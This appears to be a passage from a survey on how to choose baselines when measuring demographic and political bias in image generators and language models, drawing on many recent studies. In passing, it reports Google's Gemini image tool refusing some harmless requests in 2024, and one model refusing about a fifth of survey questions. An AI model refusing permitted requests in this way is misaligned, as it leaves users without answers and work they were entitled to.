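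That mismatch can't explain the most extreme results. The Asian share of Mistral's biologists was 87 percentage points above the baseline, and the Hispanic share of housekeepers was about 48 points above it across all four models.

### Two baselines for the same outputs

Some recent studies score the same outputs against two baselines. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?*, tested ten image generators, seven of them "unified" models that can also interpret images. Each model made 160 pictures for each of 52 occupations, or about 83,000 across all ten. One score measures equality between groups. Another, called real-world fidelity, uses Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the pictures with US and European Union workforce data.

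The two scores rank the models in almost the same order. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large came first on equality and LlamaGen second, and they traded places on fidelity. BLIP3-o came last on both.

This is probably because most of the pictures were too one-sided to match either baseline. For gender, the equality measure is the gap between the shares of men and women. LlamaGen had the smallest gap, 0.58, or a split of about 79% to 21%. BLIP3-o's gap was 0.98, or about 99% to 1%. Few occupations are that lopsided, so making a model's outputs more varied can improve both scores at once.

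Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, found a sharper conflict. They used 100 differently worded prompts per occupation to ask small open models for a person's gender. They then compared the answers with the workforce, a target they call "Real", and with a fifty-fifty split, which they call "Even". These are the average gaps for US occupations before any fine-tuning:

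| Model | Gap from "Real", in percentage points | Gap from "Even", in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.0 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.9 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.1 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.5 | 26.9 |

The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, scores worst of the four when compared with the workforce and best when compared with an even split. A developer who used only one of these comparisons to choose a model would pick or reject it depending on which one they used.

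Jiang and colleagues also trained the models toward each target. They added a marker for each gender, and the model generates one of these markers before the rest of its answer. One part of the training uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum that the Jensen-Shannon formula averages, to bring the probability of each marker close to the target. The other part trains the model to write an answer that fits the marker.

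For Qwen2.5-7B, the training reduced the gap from 13.0 to 8.6 points with the "Real" target and from 30.6 to 6.1 with the "Even" one. When the model wrote stories about a day in the worker's life, however, the gaps stayed at about 26 and 38 points. An evaluator who tested only the short answers would have concluded that the training worked, so the test should use the kind of output that people will request.

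Direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another, did worse. With the "Even" target, it left every model 50 points from its goal, with each occupation all male or all female. Although the training data was balanced, the method pushed the model toward a single answer.

### Another country or language

The choice of which region's workforce to compare with can determine whether a group appears overrepresented or underrepresented. In the tables that Zhao and colleagues used, women are 43.6% of doctors in the United States and 53.2% in the European Union, so a set of pictures of doctors with 48% women would be above the US baseline and below the EU one.

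The choice of country also affects which model looks best. On gender, LlamaGen was closest to the US data, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large was closest to the European data. The published tables list 32 US occupations and only 11 European ones, so the difference may come partly from the mix of jobs.

*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compares generated pictures with figures from Germany's Federal Employment Agency. The 21,140 pictures came from five models, including DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6.1, prompted in English and German. In technical and engineering jobs, every model except Playground v2.5 showed a smaller male majority than the German workforce has. An earlier study had found that image models were more biased than US labor statistics, but *BAFIS* found no such increase relative to the German figures.

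The difference cannot all be attributed to Germany, because the two studies tested different models, and Klassert and colleagues could match their 151 occupations only approximately to the broad sectors in the German data. A comparison by sector can also hide exaggeration within the sector. For example, if a health sector has equal numbers of nurses, 90% of them women, and ambulance drivers, 30% of them women, then women are 60% of the sector. A model that makes every nurse a woman and every driver a man produces 50% women, which looks more balanced than reality even though the model has exaggerated the stereotype in both jobs.

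A prompt that is gender-neutral in English may not be in another language. The German word *Buchhalter*, for instance, can mean any accountant but is grammatically masculine. TU Darmstadt's *Text-to-image generators reproduce and magnify role stereotypes* describes a nine-language study that tried several ways to avoid this, including indirect descriptions ("a person working as a doctor") and the "gender star", a German spelling meant to include all genders. Klassert and colleagues extended that study's prompts. With direct German prompts, over 80% of the faces from Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium were male.

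The German prompts also included feminine job titles, such as *Buchhalterin*. An average that includes the resulting pictures will overstate how often the model shows women when the user leaves gender open. An evaluator should report the results for each kind of prompt separately.

The prompt's language also affected the race of the faces Stable Diffusion 3 Medium produced, with White faces making up 68% of its output for English prompts and 97% for German ones. The European data that Zhao and colleagues used has no figures on race, so neither result can be compared with a workforce there. Klassert and colleagues instead measured how far the output was from equal shares of four labels (White, Black, Asian and Indian), though equal shares would describe Germany's population poorly.

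Visitors to a website also judged which of two models was less biased, using their own expectations of society as the baseline. DALL-E 3 ranked first overall and also came closest to equal shares. But a visitor saw at most four pictures from each model. Even if a model chose men and women with equal probability, one in eight sets of four pictures would show only one gender, so a single vote is weak evidence of the model's usual distribution.

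### Training data and the dispute over amplification

Researchers often say that image models amplify bias, meaning either that a model's outputs are more skewed than the workforce or that they are more skewed than its training data. Jiang and colleagues use the first sense for software developers, who are 21% women in their US data but only 8% women in an untuned model's answers. Studies that use the second sense compare a model's outputs with the pictures it learned from to find out whether the model added any skew.

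Preethi Seshadri, Sameer Singh and Yanai Elazar tested the second claim in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023). They compared Stable Diffusion's pictures with its public training images. At first the model seemed to exaggerate the link between gender and occupation considerably. Most of the apparent amplification disappeared when they allowed for differences between the training captions and their prompts. The captions, unlike the prompts, often stated the person's gender.

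In an invented example, a training set has 1,000 pictures of nurses, 700 of them women. Caption writers mention gender more often when it seems unusual, so they label 200 of the 300 men "male nurse" but only 50 of the 700 women "female nurse". Of the 750 pictures whose captions say just "nurse", 650 (87%) show women. A model that produces 87% women for the prompt "a nurse" has reproduced the share in the pictures whose captions resemble the prompt, though it appears to have amplified the 70% share among all the nurse pictures.

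This is a strong objection to blaming the training process for the whole gap, but the output is still just as skewed for a user who types "a nurse" and gets 87% women. The finding is most useful to a developer deciding what to fix. Here, better captions might help more than adding pictures of male nurses captioned in the same way.

Outsiders can't calculate this baseline for most commercial models because the developers keep the training data private. Some systems, such as DALL-E 3, also rewrite the user's prompt before generating anything. DALL-E 3 translates German prompts into English when it rewrites them. An auditor of such a system needs the rewritten prompt to know what the image model was given.

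### One diversity rule for every prompt

Developers can also change who appears by adding an instruction. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) asked five image models for pictures of five occupations, first with a neutral prompt such as "A CEO in an office", then with an explicit request for diversity. With the request, women rose from 0% to 90% of the software engineers generated by Google's Imagen 4.0, and White people fell from 100% to 0% of its chief executives. Grok-2's chief executives went from all male to all female. But women fell from 56% to 33% of FLUX.1-dev's chief executives.

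Raza and colleagues call some of these changes overcorrection, which means going past a target, but they don't compare the pictures with any outside population. The label is fair for Grok-2, because an all-female set is far from both the workforce and an even split, but it would be harder to justify for a set that was 60% women. Each percentage also comes from only ten pictures, which is enough to show a reversal from no women to all women but not to measure a moderate change.

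A likely cause is that the models made each picture separately. One picture of one person can't be diverse, so a model may respond to the instruction by choosing someone from an underrepresented group every time. The same difficulty appears in Jiang and colleagues' results for text, where stating the desired percentages in the prompt increased Qwen2.5-7B's gap from an even split of US workers, from 30.6 to 40.9 points. A system can avoid the problem by drawing the attribute at random from the chosen distribution and then adding it to the prompt.

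In February 2024, Google's Gemini app applied a rule of this kind to prompts the rule didn't suit and produced, among other things, pictures of people of color as Nazi soldiers. Google stopped the app from generating people and published an explanation by Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may well want a range. But the tuning failed to account for prompts that clearly should not produce one, such as those specifying a person's race or a historical setting. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google said that together these faults made the model overcompensate in some cases and refuse too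 much in others.

The rule was reasonable for a prompt about a dog walker with no stated time or place, since that prompt doesn't identify a population. "A German soldier in 1943" does identify one, and the user can expect the pictures to resemble it. It was a mistake to apply the same baseline to both prompts. An audit that used only present-day job titles could have given the tuning a good score and missed this fault, so an evaluator should include prompts that name a period, a place or a particular group.

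### Gaps that come from the labels

When a written profile states the person's gender, the evaluator only has to count. In stories and pictures, gender has to be judged, and a classifier that disagrees with what people see in a picture can create a gap even if the outputs match the baseline exactly.

If p is a group's share according to human labelers, the share that a classifier reports is

reported share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

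where s is the fraction of the group that the classifier labels correctly and f is the fraction of everyone else that it places in the group by mistake.

Zhao and colleagues built a classifier called ARES and published its errors on 720 generated pictures. It made only eight mistakes on gender but was less accurate on skin tone. It correctly classified 211 of the 240 people with medium skin (88%) and placed 23 of the 240 people with light skin (9.6%) in the medium category.

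Suppose that, in a set of 1,000 pictures, 20% of the people have medium skin and 80% have light skin, matching the baseline. If the classifier labels 88% of the medium-skinned people and 9.6% of the light-skinned people as medium, the reported medium share is 0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.096, or about 25%. That is roughly 50 people more than the expected 200, a difference of about four standard deviations. The standard-deviation test correctly rules out chance, but the gap comes from the classifier's errors.

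An evaluator who knows the error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the human-labeled share:

p = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this correction brings 25% back to 20%. It works only if the classifier's error rate on the audited pictures matches the rate used in the correction. It is therefore safer to have people label a random sample of those pictures than to rely on a published accuracy figure.

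The baseline's categories can also differ from those used to classify the portraits. US labor statistics record race but not skin tone, so Zhao and colleagues used non-Hispanic White workers as a stand-in for light skin, Black workers for dark skin, and everyone else for medium, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Suppose a workforce is 60% non-Hispanic White, 10% Black and 30% everyone else, and a third of that last group has light skin. Accurate portraits of the workforce would be about 70% light-skinned, ten points above the 60% baseline, even if the classifier made no mistakes.

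Ambiguous occupation names cause a similar problem. The same study compares pictures of "a painter" with construction painters, 7.6% of whom are women in the US data. But a model may reasonably draw an artist at an easel, and 57.7% of fine artists are women. Looking at a few pictures from each prompt would show which occupation the model drew.

Removing outputs can also distort each group's share. Raza and colleagues calculated racial percentages only from people labeled Asian, Black or White, and left out the few labeled Latino or Middle Eastern. In a set with three White, two Asian, one Black and four Latino people, this would raise the White share from 30% to 50%. Klassert and colleagues dropped pictures without a visible face. If a model drew 90 male and 10 female welders, and masks hid the faces of 50 of the men, dropping those pictures would raise women's share from 10% to 20%.

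Human labelers avoid some of a classifier's errors, though they may share one another's assumptions. In Raza and colleagues' study, at least two people labeled each picture. Their agreement was 0.82 for gender and 0.74 for race, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Even with agreement this high, another group of people might see the pictures differently. *T2IBias* (Sufian, Distante and colleagues, 2025) used assessors of different races and genders for 5,000 pictures of people in ten professions. With a panel like that, an evaluator can check whether the measured gap depends on who did the labeling.

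In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni and colleagues generated portraits from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, then grouped the portraits by visual similarity. They matched each picture of a worker to the nearest group and studied how the occupations were spread across the groups. This method avoids assigning a race to an invented person, but it makes the results harder to compare with a census, which has no category for visual similarity.

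## Justifying a target for people invented by a model

Most audits of the people a model invents take a baseline from a statistical table and measure how far the outputs are from it. Few explain why stories about doctors should match the table. Zheng and colleagues call this the missing-target problem. They go through 13 of the usual definitions of fairness, including equal selection rates and equal error rates, and none yields a target, because they constrain decisions about real people.

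Zheng and colleagues therefore propose that an evaluator must defend four commitments before treating a distribution as a target. Their benchmark, AP-Bench, uses their own position on each.

### One prompt through the four commitments

Suppose a model is asked to invent a character who is "a doctor in England and Wales", and an evaluator wants to assess the religion of the characters it produces.

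The evaluator first has to state what the outputs distribute, what they will be used for, and what counts as one output. For Zheng and colleagues, repeated stories distribute the possibility of appearing as a doctor in that society. The use is general because nobody has asked for a simulated workforce, a historical scene or a story for a particular audience. Each story counts as one output, classified by its main character.

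The evaluator must next decide whose representation counts. This means naming a population, saying what makes someone a member, and explaining why including or excluding those people matters for this use. Zheng and colleagues choose the residents of England and Wales.

The evaluator then decides how to divide weight among the members. AP-Bench gives every resident the same weight, so the target for each religion is its share of the population.

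Finally, the evaluator needs data. In the 2021 census, 49.2% of residents were Christian, 39.6% had no religion, 6.9% were Muslim, and the remaining 4.4% belonged to five smaller categories. In 30 stories, we would expect about 15 Christian doctors, 12 with no religion, two Muslims and one from the other categories. The target would be the same for nurses or cleaners, because none of the choices depended on the job.

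An evaluator who can't defend their answer at one of the steps has no target and should stop there. AP-Bench, for example, has no religion target for China and has race or ethnicity targets for only five of its 12 places, because the available data didn't support more.

### Why residents count and job-holders may not

Zheng and colleagues argue that the place named in the prompt identifies the society the story represents, while the job only restricts what the character does. If some residents of that place follow a religion, an evaluator needs a reason to treat that religion as incompatible with being a doctor.

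Current doctors are a different kind of group because it includes only people who got the job. A workforce's make-up reflects both fair and unfair influences. In *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) propose asking what harm or benefit is at stake, what would justify unequal treatment, and which differences between people are morally arbitrary. We can't answer any of these questions from a table of doctors by religion, even an accurate one.

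Workforce figures can still be a justified target. A health service that wants 10,000 invented doctors to test its pension software has a good reason to make them resemble its real staff. Historical reconstruction is another exception. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports that instructions to diversify pictures of historical events made them markedly less accurate. In both cases, the evaluator can state and defend fidelity as the aim.

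A target based on qualified people, like the teachers in *Hazelwood*, would also need its own justification. That baseline made sense in hiring because a school can't hire someone without a teaching certificate. This practical reason doesn't apply to invented characters, since a writer can give any of them a medical degree.

### Weight per person and weight per category

An equal-category baseline assigns 12.5% of the invented people to each of the eight religious categories in England and Wales. Jewish residents are 0.48% of the population and Christians are 49.15%, so each Jewish resident gets about 100 times as much weight as each Christian. An evaluator could defend that, but would have to explain why treating categories equally justifies treating their members so unequally.

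The result also depends on how the statistical agency drew up its list. AP-Bench's list for England and Wales has separate entries for Sikhs and "other religion", which together get 25% under equal categories. The list for Canada has seven entries and includes Sikhs under "other religions", which gets 14.3%. Merging the two England and Wales entries in the same way would lower their combined target from 25% to 14.3%, even though residents' religions stayed the same. With equal weight per person, their combined target is about 1.6% either way.

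Egypt is a harder case. Its list has seven religious categories, but Muslims and Christians make up about 99.99% of the population. An equal-category target would assign five-sevenths of all Egyptian characters to groups that make up the remaining 0.01%.

### What AP-Bench found

AP-Bench combines 12 places with six jobs (doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, CEO and cleaner), two formats and two kinds of prompt. Six models answered every combination 30 times, producing 51,840 outputs. A seventh model then labeled the main character in each output, using only what the text stated and never guessing from a name or a job.

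Half of the prompts didn't mention demographics. In response to these, the models mentioned race, religion or sexual orientation too rarely for Zheng and colleagues to calculate useful shares. The main results therefore come from the other half, which included an instruction to state these attributes and gender but didn't specify which values to choose.

The paper scores the outputs with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 1. A cell is one combination of attribute, place, job and format. The overall score averages race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation equally, and leaves out gender:

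| Model | Divergence from population targets | Divergence from equal categories | Drop in overall score | Average change per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.508 | 0.462 | 0.046 | 0.279 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.554 | 0.486 | 0.068 | 0.333 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.556 | 0.487 | 0.069 | 0.311 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.561 | 0.493 | 0.068 | 0.355 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.599 | 0.558 | 0.041 | 0.330 |
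| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.606 | 0.536 | 0.070 | 0.333 |

Chance can't explain divergences this large. A model that matched the population targets exactly would almost always score below about 0.033 with samples of this size.

The overall scores change by only 0.04 to 0.07 when the baseline is equal categories instead of the population, because increases in some cells offset decreases in others. The last column shows how much the typical cell changed, regardless of direction. Zheng and colleagues also counted a cell as close to its target if its divergence was within 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Changing the baseline changed whether 12.8% to 40.0% of cells counted as close, depending on the model and the cutoff.

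Even a partial shift from population shares to equal shares can change the ranking. With a target of 80% population shares and 20% equal shares, Llama 4 Maverick moved ahead of Kimi K3, and Qwen3.7-Max moved ahead of Claude Sonnet 5. Every model scored best against a blend with about 60% to 70% of the weight on equal shares.

Sexual orientation contributes most to the overall scores. Its divergence ranges from 0.776 to 0.933, compared with 0.231 to 0.344 for religion. The targets are between 94% and 98% straight, so the three models with averages above 0.9 must have made hardly any of their characters straight. This may reflect the prompt more than the models' habits, because an instruction to state a character's sexual orientation may imply that the orientation is unusual.

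In a follow-up experiment, asking for one attribute at a time produced different distributions from asking for all four together. The average divergence between the two was 0.111 to 0.233, depending on the model. The headline scores therefore shouldn't be read as a measure of whom these models invent when nobody asks about demographics.

### From divergence to unfairness

A score of 0.6 shows only that the outputs are far from the target. Zheng and colleagues say that an evaluator needs two further premises to conclude that the outputs are unfair.

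The first assumption is that unfairness in this kind of output is divergence from the best-justified target. Someone could reject this and hold that fairness only requires every group to appear sometimes. A model could also match the target shares and still portray a group badly, for example by including the right number of Muslim doctors but making all of them incompetent.

The second premise is that the measured score is close to the divergence that matters. The evaluator uses a limited sample to stand in for the model's long-run behavior, census data for the population whose representation counts, and the few targets anyone has considered for all those that someone might defend. Collecting more outputs improves only the sample. Zheng and colleagues don't claim that these few targets include every defensible one, so they report divergence without judging fairness.

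### Whether past injustice settles the question

A common argument against workforce figures is that discrimination helped to produce them. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) shows why that argument is incomplete. Statistical parity means that a system selects every group at the same rate, so the impact ratio is 1. The paper describes four stages: the potential people are born with, the abilities they develop, the evidence a decision-maker has about those abilities, and the decision. Groups can start with equal potential and become unequal at any later stage.

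This suggests that a system should select groups at equal rates if, and only if, the groups have equal potential at birth and later differences come from injustice or faulty measurement. Hertweck and colleagues think this rule is the most natural moral reading of earlier work but reject it because of two counterexamples.

In the first case, poverty caused by discrimination forces one group to live near polluting factories, and more of its babies develop a severe disorder. A treatment before birth prevents the disorder but causes migraines. A perfectly accurate test identifies the babies who need it, so the poorer group receives more treatment. The rule would require equal treatment rates, which would mean treating a healthy baby or leaving a sick one untreated. Nobody has a reason to want that, even though the original difference was unjust.

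The second example involves drones that rescue people from a flood. One group lives mostly in the crowded city, where a drone is more likely to save someone, and the other lives mostly in the suburbs. Sending drones wherever they will save the most people gives the city group ten times the chance of rescue. No injustice led people to live where they do, yet Hertweck and colleagues argue for rescuing fewer people in total to make the groups' chances more equal, because everyone needs rescue equally. They admit that this example is less decisive than the first.

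In both cases, the answer depends on what the system distributes and what it is worth to the people affected. The same is true of invented people, although the analogy is loose because nobody receives a treatment or a rescue. Suppose a hospital asks a model to invent patients to help plan its clinics. If pollution has unjustly made one group sicker, that group should appear more often among the invented patients, since equal shares would leave it with too few appointments. If the same hospital wants pictures of doctors for a school visit, the injustice that shaped the current workforce may be a good reason for the pictures to differ from its makeup.

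### The case for workforce realism

Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, define bias as deviation from whichever distribution suits the application, either an equal split or the real-world distribution. They argue that a model that doesn't reflect reality is likely to mislead people. About 92% of US dental assistants are women, so a careers website whose invented assistants were half men would give students the wrong idea of the job. The choice of distribution also changed the paper's findings, since the Llama and Qwen chat models it tested showed no bias when measured against an equal split but notable bias when measured against the real workforce.

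This is a good argument whenever users will treat the outputs as information. It is weaker for fiction, because one story about a male dental assistant doesn't imply anything about how common such men are. A defender could answer that readers form a general impression from many stories. That is plausible, but the same readers might also conclude from realistic stories that men don't belong in the job.

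Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, separate the cases by the question asked. They expect a model to be accurate when asked which group has the highest rate of something, but even-handed when asked which of four people probably shoplifted, because a group statistic shouldn't settle a question about an individual. They also prove that the two aims conflict. If a model answers two-option factual questions with 90% accuracy, its score for evenness on those questions can't exceed about 0.47 out of 1. But the proof concerns a single set of questions, so a model can be accurate on the factual ones and even-handed on the others, and developers don't have to choose one aim for both.

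Realism also requires a precise definition of the job. Women are 46% of US cleaners, according to *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), but that figure combines janitors, about 29% of whom are women, with maids and housekeepers, about 89% of whom are. Only 8% to 20% of the cleaners generated by the image models in that audit were women, which is too few by any of these figures. If a model generated 35% women, that would be too many for janitors but too few for cleaners as a whole.

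### The case for equal categories

A target based on population shares can leave small groups almost absent from a model's outputs. American Indians and Alaska Natives who report no other race and are not Hispanic make up 0.68% of US residents. Even if a model matched the population, about four in five sets of 30 characters would include none of them. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of diversity in model outputs, treats this kind of erasure as a harm and more varied output as the remedy.

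Another argument appeals to symmetry. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defends giving opposing political sides equal weight, partly because this protects the smaller side from the power of the larger one. But the paper gives equal weight only to sides whose views enough people hold. Giving demographic groups equal weight would require a similar population threshold, as Egypt's seven religious categories show.

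A minimum share for small groups would address the worry about invisibility more directly. The evaluator would have to say which groups it covers, how high the minimum is, and which groups' shares shrink to make room. For American Indian characters to appear in most sets of 30, for instance, their share must be at least 2.3%, well below the 12.5% that equal categories would give them.

### The case for corrective targets

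Some harms may call for showing a group more often than its actual share. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) gives an example from Kenya, where some people believe there is little point in educating blind children because few jobs await them. An organization of Kenyans with vision impairments wants pictures of blind students in school and blind adults in careers, to counter that belief. Pictures that matched current employment would reinforce it.

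The difficulty is getting from that aim to a number. Zheng and colleagues give a simple formula:

corrected share = (w × p) / (sum of w × p over all groups)

A target can give one group more weight than the rest of the population. If the group is 10% of the population and everyone else has a weight of 1, a weight of 2 gives it about 18% of the characters and a weight of 3 gives it 25%. People can agree that the group deserves more visibility and still disagree about which of these targets to use. The evaluator also has to show that the group is disadvantaged in this setting, because a small group may be powerful and a large one excluded.

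In the project behind the Kenyan example, three disability organizations, two in Kenya and one in the United States, each collected 400 photographs that showed how their members wanted to appear. One leader from each community rated generated images from 1 to 5, and a model trained on the ratings predicted a leader's judgments better than standard image metrics did. This is a promising way to assess how a picture portrays someone, though it relies on one person to speak for each community. The method uses no percentages and doesn't establish how often blind people should appear when a user asks for "a teacher".

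### The case for following the user

The last option is to set no demographic target and give users what they ask for. This is appealing after the Gemini episode, in which a hidden rule overrode the historical setting in people's prompts. In *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 29 people build collages with four image tools. One tool silently rewrote prompts to add diversity, and participants tended to find the results inauthentic. Another showed them competing interpretations of their subject, with reasons drawn from Wikipedia, and let them choose. Participants cited diversity as a reason for adding 48% of their images with this tool, compared with 28% with the one that silently rewrote prompts. The sample is small, but the results suggest that people objected more to having diversity imposed on them than to diversity itself.

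A user's first idea may itself be a stereotype, so Shaw and colleagues don't conclude that tools should simply produce what users ask for. They also doubt that anyone can clearly separate the prompts that call for accuracy from those that don't. For example, audiences loved the musical *Hamilton*, which cast people of color as the American founders.

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, let the user choose equal shares, real statistics or a custom mix, then check how closely the pictures follow the choice. They don't claim to know which choice is correct. If the user picks real statistics, the check can show only that the pictures moved in the expected direction, because the target is in racial categories but the system measures skin tone.

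Deferring to the user works well when the user states a preference. Most prompts for "a doctor" don't state one, and the model still has to invent someone. Nizam and Davis needed a default for this reason. Their experiments used global statistics where available and equal shares of six skin types for prompts such as "a smiling person". A developer can't avoid having a default, though an evaluator can report it without judging it.

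### How well supported is the premise about residents?

When a story names a place and has no stated purpose, the place's residents seem a better baseline than equal shares for each category, mainly because the result doesn't depend on how someone drew up the list of categories. Residents have a smaller advantage over current job-holders as a baseline. Zheng and colleagues concede that the words "in England and Wales" don't by themselves make residents the relevant population, so they adopt the choice of residents as a premise that others may reject.

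A critic could fairly say that "a doctor in England and Wales" refers most naturally to the doctors who work there. Zheng and colleagues answer that the prompt asks for an invented person and doesn't sample a real worker. But an invented person isn't a sample of the residents either, so this reply weakens the case for both baselines equally. The remaining argument for using residents is the moral one that nobody should have to get the job before people like them can appear in stories about it. That view is reasonable, but someone who thinks fiction should show working life as it is need not accept it.

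The paper's description of the use also makes the premise fit the conclusion closely. If an evaluator declares that the stories represent a society in general, its residents are almost bound to be the right population. Declaring a different use can make the right population citizens, the intended readers, speakers of a language or the people who use the product. Zheng and colleagues list all of these and leave most of them undecided.

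Using residents as the baseline also raises practical problems. Borders and migration rules affect who becomes a resident, so residence isn't a neutral condition. Most of the AP-Bench figures for race and religion include children, who can't be doctors, while several of the figures for sexual orientation cover only adults. Chief Justice Burger objected similarly in *Castaneda*, when the majority counted people who could not serve on a grand jury. And if a prompt names no place, the evaluator has no residents to count, unless the population is the whole world.

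Evidence about how stories affect readers would help most. If realistic stories discouraged children from jobs that few people like them hold, the case for a target based on residents, or for a corrective target, would be stronger. If readers made worse decisions because they took invented characters as a guide to who does which job, the case for workforce figures would be stronger. AP-Bench measures the characters' demographics, not their effects on readers, so it can't be used to determine which of these happens more.

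## Political and moral opinions: whose views serve as the baseline

A model that favors a higher minimum wage is to the left of some populations and to the right of others, so an evaluator who calls its opinions skewed has to say whose opinions should be the baseline. Options include adults in one country, the model's users, people worldwide, and experts. Some evaluators instead look for a neutral midpoint between two sides, but then they have to decide what the sides are.

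### Comparing answers with opinion polls

Polls are a convenient starting point because each one describes a known population. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) asked nine language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls of US adults. Its dataset, OpinionQA, includes the answers of the public as a whole and of 60 demographic groups.

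For each question, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers with the shares of people who chose them. Their measure is the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how many steps it moves along the scale. For a question with N answers,

similarity = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

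and the overall score is the average across questions. Suppose the four answers run from "a great deal" to "not at all" and everyone in the poll chooses "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67. A model that always answers "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

None of the nine models matched the US public's opinions well. Most were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change, and all 60 demographic groups were closer to the public than any model was. The OpenAI models trained with human feedback were closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. One of them, text-davinci-003, scored 0.721 for similarity to liberals and 0.661 for similarity to very conservative people.

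A model can lean toward a group without resembling it closely. An older model, ada, was slightly closer to very conservative people (0.811) than to very liberal ones (0.791), yet it was closer to both groups than text-davinci-003 was. The newer model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, so it couldn't resemble any group whose members disagree.

The measure can even favor random guessing. If the public splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across four answers, a model that gives each answer a 25% chance scores 0.83, while one that always gives the most popular answer scores 0.67. An evaluator should therefore report the score for random guessing next to the model's score.

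Another difficulty is that when the public is polarized, a neutral model can score the same on this measure as an extreme one. If half the public is at one end of a five-point scale and half is at the other, a model that always chooses the midpoint scores 0.5, and so does a model that always chooses one end.

### One model and several countries

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They scored similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence used for invented people. The one model they tested, from Anthropic, gave answers closest to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some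 European and South American countries.

One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. Suppose an imaginary model chooses the economy 45% of the time and, for simplicity, that everyone who doesn't choose the economy chooses democracy:

| Public | Share choosing the economy | Gap from the model, in percentage points | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
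| United States | 41.2% | 3.8 | 0.97 |
| Turkey | 48.7% | 3.7 | 0.97 |
| Russia | 83.1% | 38.1 | 0.66 |

The model looks representative when the baseline is the US public, but heavily skewed toward democracy when it is the Russian public. The model is also as close to the Turkish public as to the US public, so its closeness to Americans on this question doesn't show that it has distinctively American views. The real model chose the economy only 1.35% of the time, which put it far from all three publics.

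The baseline for "people worldwide" also depends on how countries are weighted. If these three countries were the whole world, weighting them equally would put the economy at 58%, while weighting them by population (roughly 340 million, 85 million and 145 million) would put it at 53%.

A developer who avoids choosing a baseline by having the model adapt to each user's country may still get answers that misrepresent opinion there. Durmus and colleagues tested this approach by asking a model how someone from a given country would answer. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked to answer as a Russian. When the questions were asked in Russian, its answers were still closer to Americans' answers than to Russians'.

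### Newer models and other populations

A more recent study, *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), breaks the public down by social group as well as by country. It compared ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. The models were closer to people with more education and income and to people in Western Europe. A respondent's country predicted their similarity to the models about as well as 15 social characteristics combined, and using both gave the best predictions. Comparing models only with national averages would therefore miss some of the people whose views the models reflect poorly.

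The overall scores ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7, but they measure something different from the OpinionQA scores. Wightman and colleagues took each model's most common answer from 20 attempts and averaged its distance from every respondent's answer. This method favors answers near the middle of public opinion. With the 40-30-20-10 split, the second answer would score highest, although more people chose the first. A model may therefore score high by giving moderate answers, even if its answers don't reflect how people differ.

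Refusals also affected which opinions could be compared. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 20.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for Mistral's large model. Wightman and colleagues left out eight questions so that they could compare all ten models on the same set. Most of the eight concerned controversial topics or specific institutions, where users may most want to know about a skew.

Surveys also go out of date. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models with World Values Survey answers from 2017 to 2022. If public opinion has changed since then, a model that reflects current views will appear skewed.

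Elected politicians can also serve as the baseline. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire on national policy and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All the models were left of the parliamentary average. Barmettler then had leading models vote on 48 real referendums. Across the eight models in the main comparison, agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than agreement with the Centre party on the questionnaire, but 22 points lower on the referendums.

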